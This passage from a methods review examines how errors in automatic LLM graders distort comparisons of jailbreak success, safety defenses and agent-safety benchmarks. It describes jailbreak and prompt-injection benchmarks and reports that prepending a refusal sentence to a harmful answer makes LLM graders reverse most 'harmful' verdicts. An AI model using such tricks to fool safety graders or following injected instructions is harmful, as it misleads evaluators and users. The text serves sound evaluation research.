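Timm and colleagues provide better evidence for their ranking of four leading models, because they checked the grader's errors for each model. Their automatic grader agreed with people on 89% of 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3% from each of the others, so false positives can't explain a large difference between models. Missed jailbreaks are a greater concern, because the grader missed 33% of them in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity. If two models each failed half the time,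 one only on biology and the other only on cybersecurity, their measured failure rates would be about 34% and 44%.

Zhang's HarmBench experiment and the Bengali benchmark both support a broad order of the models, but not the order of models with similar scores.

### Defenses

Testing a defense means comparing the same model with and without it, which avoids some differences in style. But many defenses also change the form of the responses. They may produce short refusals, add warnings or divide the answer into sections. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any defenses, but it mentions Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. If a grader's error rates depend on form, they may change when the defense is switched on.

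In Gao's experiments, adding a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer, without changing the rest, made the three language-model graders reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. A useless defense that only added this sentence would therefore seem to remove much of the harm these graders had detected. The HarmBench classifier changed only 0.4% of its verdicts. Two annotators examined 80 reversed verdicts, including some from other harmless additions, and found that the harmful content was still there in every case.

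#### A safety prompt for medical questions

The most informative test of a defense is a medical study, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026). It tested a prompt that tells a model to list the available and missing evidence and to avoid a firm conclusion when too much is missing. Four models each answered 300 medical questions with and without the prompt. A response counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment without enough information.

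| | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to GPT-5.4-nano | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 points |
| Unsafe according to Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | not given | 13.1 points |

Kappa between the two graders was only 0.19, but the prompt helped according to both. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 responses unsafe that Sonnet labeled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Clinicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 disputed cases that they were able to judge.

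GPT-5.4-nano's false positive rate also differed between the two prompts. In a sample balanced across models and prompts, the clinicians considered 6.7% of responses unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%, including all the unsafe ones, so it must have flagged about 40% of the safe ones. With the safety prompt, it flagged only 24.7% of all responses, so its false positive rate there can't have been much above 25%. Much of the measured improvement was therefore a drop in false positives.

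Afrasyab also tested whether the new format alone explained the result, by using the same section headings with different instructions.

| Instructions | Unsafe according to GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 46.7% |
| Headings only | 37.7% |
| Headings, with instructions not to overreach | 22.9% |
| Headings, with instructions to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

The headings alone lowered the rate by 9 points. Afrasyab attributes this to more structured reasoning, but the grader may also have reacted to the format. The further drop of about 15 points is better evidence of a real change, because the format stayed the same. Any evaluator can hold the format constant in this way when a defense gives responses a distinctive form.

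The direction of the overall effect is thus well supported, but its size and the differences between models are not. The two graders' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by less than 5 for Grok 4.3. In a smaller test with contradictory evidence, the safety prompt seemed to make Gemini worse when GPT-5.4-nano was the grader and better when Sonnet was. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses on questions with complete information from 80.3% to 50.3%, which the safety rates don't reflect.

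#### Defenses against jailbreaks

Comparable evidence on jailbreak defenses is thin. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) has the clearest human check. Two people independently labeled responses from Falcon-Mamba, a language model, with and without a defense that steers its internal activity toward refusal. All 20 undefended responses were harmful, and none of the 18 defended ones were. Despite the small samples, the 95% intervals are far apart, at 84% to 100% and 0% to 18%. In the same study, two versions of the method tested on another model had harmful shares of 14.3% and 6.7%. Those shares represent about two responses out of 14 and one out of 15, which are too few to rank the versions.

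The study's main automatic grader, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged five of 97 responses and missed no harmful ones. The paper concludes from this that its defense results are conservative, but as with *SARSteer*, that doesn't follow if the false alarms are mostly on responses produced without the defense.

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant image to a request made a caption-based defense more effective. Four graders judged the same saved responses. They disagreed most on attacks disguised as code, but all four found a significant drop in attack success there. By one grader's judgments, success rates on three models fell from 21% to 6%, 31% to 3% and 17% to 0%. The graders' overall rates differed by a factor of two to four because they disagreed about runnable code that lacked the harmful part. *0%, 45%, or 99%*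 (2026) appears to report the same panel of graders, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It also found that switching from GPT-5-nano to the stricter GPT-5-mini did not change the direction of the effect for any combination of model and attack.

Other papers do not make the necessary check. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) collected responses with and without defenses and compared four graders with human labels, but it reports only one accuracy and one kappa for each grader (0.82 and 0.64 for the HarmBench classifier). *PandaGuard* (2025) found a kappa of only 0.07 to 0.13 between a keyword grader and several language models. The keyword grader gave higher attack success rates for every defense, perhaps only because it is stricter. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results for its defense under several graders because their verdicts correlate only moderately. This guards against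 relying on one unusual grader, but not against an error that all of them make on defended responses.

### The evidence side by side

| Comparison | Graders | Agreement | Rank stability | Error rates checked by system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: eight attacks | Three | Not measured on single responses | Tau of 0.67, −0.47 and −0.47 | No | Translation attack is weak as tested; no ranking of the rest |
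| *A Coin Flip for Safety*: plain requests and four attacks | One for screening, four others, and people | Doesn't predict accuracy | First place became last in one case | Precision only | Uncorrected ranking unreliable; corrected ranking provisional |
| Wan and colleagues: two attacks | Eight | Kappa with people 0.21 to 0.81 | Same order under all eight | For one attack | Order supported; size of gap uncertain |
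| Erez and colleagues: 25 attack categories | Two | Disagreement from 1.3% to 97% | Not reported | No | Don't rank the categories |
| Wan and colleagues: two models | Eight, and one person | Kappa with that person 0.21 to 0.81 | Two graders give opposite orders | Yes | Too close to rank |
| Nguyen and colleagues: three models | Three | Not measured on single responses | Same order under all three | No | Vicuna most vulnerable; other two less certain |
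| Timm and colleagues: four models | One combined verdict, and people | 89% with people | Not tested by changing graders | Yes | Large differences supported |
| Afrasyab: medical safety prompt | Two, and clinicians | Kappa of 0.19 | Same overall direction | Not separately for each prompt | Direction supported; size uncertain |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*: one defense | Four, and two people | Kappa with people 0.74 to 0.94 | Human labels confirm the direction | People labeled both conditions | Large effect supported on one model |
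| *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*: defense with and without a decoy | Four | Rates differ two- to fourfold | Same direction under all four | No | Direction supported unless the graders share an error |

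## Deciding what may be claimed and reporting it

The verdicts in the last column of that table rest on four checks, which an evaluator can run in order for any two systems, A and B, where A has the higher measured rate. The first check needs only good records and the last needs human labels, so if a comparison fails early, the evaluator doesn't have to pay for labeling.

| Check | Strongest claim left if it fails | Possible remedy |
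|---|---|---|
| 1. Do both rates measure the same thing, with the same requests, attempts and success criterion? | Each rate separately, with no comparison | Rescore saved responses so that the conditions match |
| 2. Is A's rate higher under every grader and prompt? | The order depends on the grader | Leave the pair unresolved |
| 3. Is the gap larger than the minimum detectable difference? | These particular graders flagged A's responses more often | Add graders or requests, whichever contributes more error |
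| 4. Is the lower confidence limit of the gap larger than $d$, the largest plausible difference in error rates? | Graders of this kind flag A's responses more often | Label responses and correct each system's rate |

A comparison that passes all four supports the claim that A gives harmful help more often than B, on requests like these and by this criterion. The size of the gap remains uncertain. The evaluator should use an upper confidence limit for $d$.

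The second check gets stricter as the panel grows. If each grader has a 95% chance of ordering a pair correctly and their mistakes are independent, three graders will all be right 86% of the time, but twelve will all be right only 54% of the time. An evaluator with a large panel might therefore report that eleven of twelve graders agree and rely on the third check. Dropping the dissenting grader afterward is fair only if the evaluator set the grounds for exclusion in advance.

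High agreement with people can't replace the fourth check. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent grader leaves little noise to hide a small bias. Some risk remained when graders gave yes-or-no verdicts and agreement was measured with kappa. In one demonstration, graders in "substantial agreement" with people produced a highly statistically significant difference where none existed.

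### Correcting each system's rate

Human labels make it possible to correct the measured rates. Solving the formula for the observed rate for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978 and was originally a tool for disease screening:

$$\hat a = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example of a reversed order, the grader reported 46% for A and 54% for B. Correcting each figure with that system's own error rates gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50% for A and (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 40% for B, which restores the right order.

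In practice the error rates are themselves estimates. With $n$ graded responses, $m_1$ labeled harmful responses, $m_0$ labeled harmless ones and an observed rate of $r$, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{\hat a^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\hat a)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}\right]$$

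Suppose the grader judges 400 responses from each system, and people and the grader both judge a separate random sample of 200 from each. The table shows what each method would report on average.

| Method | Gap, A minus B | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −8 points | −15 to −1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates pooled over both systems | −14 points | −26 to −2 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own error rates | 10 points | −7 to 27 |
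| Human labels alone | 10 points | 0 to 20 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points | 2 to 18 |

Pooling the error rates makes the mistake worse. Using the same TPR and FPR for both systems divides the observed gap by $J$, which enlarges the gap but can never change the order. Fiedler found this in the biology comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader, a shared correction widened the gap in the wrong direction from 12.7 points to 33.0. Using each model's own error rates no longer gave a confidently wrong order, but the interval ran from −64 to 53 points.

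Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the models before using a shared correction. The index is the same for both models in the example above, so comparing the TPR and the FPR separately is safer.

The table also shows that human labels alone can be more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates that if the TPR equals the specificity (1 − FPR), both must be at least about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than human labels alone, even with unlimited grader verdicts. None of the seven graders it tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

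The correction can also produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. On Amazon data, the correction kept the order of the catalogs. On MovieLens data, where specificity was estimated from only three labels, three of four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the correction would give a rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's TPR.

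### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the grader's verdicts to make them more precise. If $\bar h$ is the rate that people find in a random labeled sample, $r_L$ the grader's rate on that sample, and $r$ its rate on the large unlabeled set, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \bar h + \lambda\,(r - r_L)$$

Suppose people find 10% of 200 labeled responses harmful, and the grader flags 16% of those responses but 15% of 2,000 unlabeled ones. The labeled sample apparently contained slightly more harmful responses than usual, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate drops by the one-point difference, to 9%. A version called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, which gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are uninformative.

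How much this helps depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited grader verdicts, the variance of the estimate is $1 - \rho^2$ times what it would be with human labels alone. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and the grader too poor to use when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. In the example with systems A and B, $\rho^2$ is about 0.35, which explains why the interval shrank so little.

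Evaluators should label a random sample of each system's own responses, as when measuring error rates. They also shouldn't use earlier results to choose what to label next unless their method is designed for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan.

Some comparisons cannot be corrected. In Fiedler's biology test, even PPI++, which found the right direction, estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator with the most favorable result. If nobody can collect better labels, the evaluator should withdraw the comparison.

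### When averaging graders helps

Averaging several graders' rates also averages their errors. If one grader overstates A's lead over B by 6 points and another understates it by 4, the average is off by only 1 point. If both overstate it by those amounts, the average is off by 5. More graders can therefore help with the second and third checks, but they can't replace the labels that the fourth requires.

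A majority vote has the same weakness. Erez and colleagues took a majority vote of three language models to grade responses to Garak's attacks. The vote was right on 88.1% of responses, slightly below the 89.3% of the best single grader. Accuracy was measured against another language model's labels, which matched one person's labels on 93% of 200 responses. In the Leak Replay category, the best of the three graders was right 79% of the time, and the other two were right 61% and 57% of the time. These two often outvoted the best grader when they were wrong, so the vote was right only 64% of the time.

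### Leaving close pairs unresolved

A ranking can leave the order of some systems undecided. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair *resolved* if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, and *unresolved* otherwise. The resolved pairs determine which ranks each system could have. As in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems shown to be better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number shown to be worse.

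Zhang's six models pass the first check because the requests, attempts and definition of harm were the same for all six. On the second check, eleven of the fifteen pairs keep the same order under every prompt, with no ties.

The third check can use a rough calculation that combines the variation between prompts with the chance variation from having only 400 requests, and allows for fifteen comparisons at once. This also excludes the pair GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose average gap is 5.6 points when about 8 would be needed. The other ten pairs pass.

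| System | Lower harmful-response rate than | Possible ranks (1 = lowest rate) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Kimi K2.5, Sonnet 4-6, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3 | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sonnet 4-6, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3 | 1 to 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | 2 to 5 |
| Sonnet 4-6 | DeepSeek V3 | 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3 | 3 to 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | None | 6 |

Ranges like these are more accurate than groups of tied systems. Kimi is unresolved against both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet, but GPT-4.1 and Sonnet are resolved against each other, so no grouping would describe all three correctly.

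DeepSeek's position is more secure than MiniMax's. Zhang dropped 4.6% of the verdicts as unreadable, more than MiniMax's average harmful rate of 1.6%. In a check that seems to use the verdicts from the second experiment, counting the unreadable ones as harmful widened the range of MiniMax's rates across prompts from 4.2 to 8.8 points.

Nobody can make the fourth check, because Zhang had no human labels. If Sonnet is unusually strict with DeepSeek's style of answer, the same error could appear under all twelve prompts. The absolute rates have even less support, since they changed so much with the prompt. Only one of these two wordings of the result is justified.

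| Overclaim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 is the safest of the six models, with a harmful-response rate of 1.6%. DeepSeek V3 is sixteen times as dangerous. | Claude Sonnet 4-6 graded the same responses to 400 HarmBench requests under twelve prompts. It flagged DeepSeek V3 most often under every prompt and MiniMax M2 least often, with one tie with GPT-4.1. We do not rank GLM-5, Sonnet 4-6 and Kimi K2.5 among themselves. We have no human labels, so these results may reflect grader error, and we make no claim about absolute rates. |

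Human labels can also go directly into a partial ranking. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines a few human comparisons with many made by a language model, and gives each system a set of possible ranks. The true ranking should fall within these sets with a probability the user chooses, if the samples are large.

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the evaluator looks at the results only once. If the evaluator checks them repeatedly and stops when the ranking seems clear, false conclusions become much more common. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results arrived. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

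Their own method avoids this with imaginary bets. For each pair, a gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each request, betting that one system will score higher than the other. If that system is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make a profit and is very unlikely ever to build up a large sum. In a simple version for six systems, a pair counts as resolved once the gambler has 600 units, however often anyone checks the results. This protects against stopping early because of a lucky run, but not against a biased grader, which would also make the gambler rich.

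### What a ranking covers

Even a ranking that passes all four checks holds only for the stated kind of grader, requests and success criterion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. AgentHarm consists of direct requests for harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent place malicious instructions in the data that the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to break rules to meet a target.

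The rankings were almost unrelated. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench, yet every hidden instruction in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10 ($p$ = 0.94), below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings.

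The exact value of $W$ calls for some caution because it covers only eleven of the models (one didn't finish AgentHarm), and ten of those eleven tied at zero on InjecAgent. Recalculating $W$ from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both values are still below the average for random rankings, so the conclusion doesn't change.

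The benchmarks test different risks, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Within AgentDojo, the rankings from four simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency, were similar, with taus of 0.76 to 0.92. A model can therefore be consistently safer than another on one risk and consistently more dangerous on a different one. A report that calls a model "safer" should always name the risk, as in "less likely to follow instructions hidden in documents".

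### Reporting checklist

- The claim, and the risk, requests, attempts and success criterion it covers.
- The exact version and full prompt of every grader, and how the evaluator chose the panel.
- Each system's rate under each grader, with the number of missing verdicts.
- For each pair, how many graders favor each side, the average gap and the minimum detectable difference.
- The grader's true and false positive rates for each system, with intervals and the number of labels, or a statement that nobody measured them.
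- Whether the rates are raw or corrected, and whether the systems shared a correction.
- Possible ranks, with unresolved pairs left open.
- How often each system refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would rank as the safest.

### Using a ranking in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know if its risk is acceptable. A ranking of six models doesn't establish this, because all six may be safe enough or too dangerous.

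Rankings are still useful for some decisions. If a developer has to choose between two versions of a defense that cost the same and are equally helpful, it only needs to know which one works better. If a new model is clearly more dangerous than the one already in use, that may be reason enough to delay it, even if nobody knows either model's true rate.

Approving a model because it seems no worse than the last one is much riskier. Two models that the evaluation can't rank may still differ by several points, and these differences can add up across releases. If an evaluation can only detect gaps of 3 points or more, five releases in a row could each be 2 points worse than the one before. The last would then be 10 points worse than the original, without any comparison detecting the decline. Comparing every release with the original model would reveal it, but the developer would still need evidence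 that the original was safe enough.

A ranking alone is therefore better evidence for holding a model back than for releasing it. A developer may not need a precise estimate to show that a rate is below a limit. The observed rate includes all the harmful responses that the grader catches, so the true rate can't be higher than the observed rate divided by the TPR. If a grader catches at least half of harmful responses and flags 4% of all responses, the true rate is at most 8%, apart from sampling error. When harm is rare, it is simpler to have people check responses directly. If they find no harmful responses in a random sample of 300, the 95% upper limit on the harmful-response rate for those requests is about 1%.
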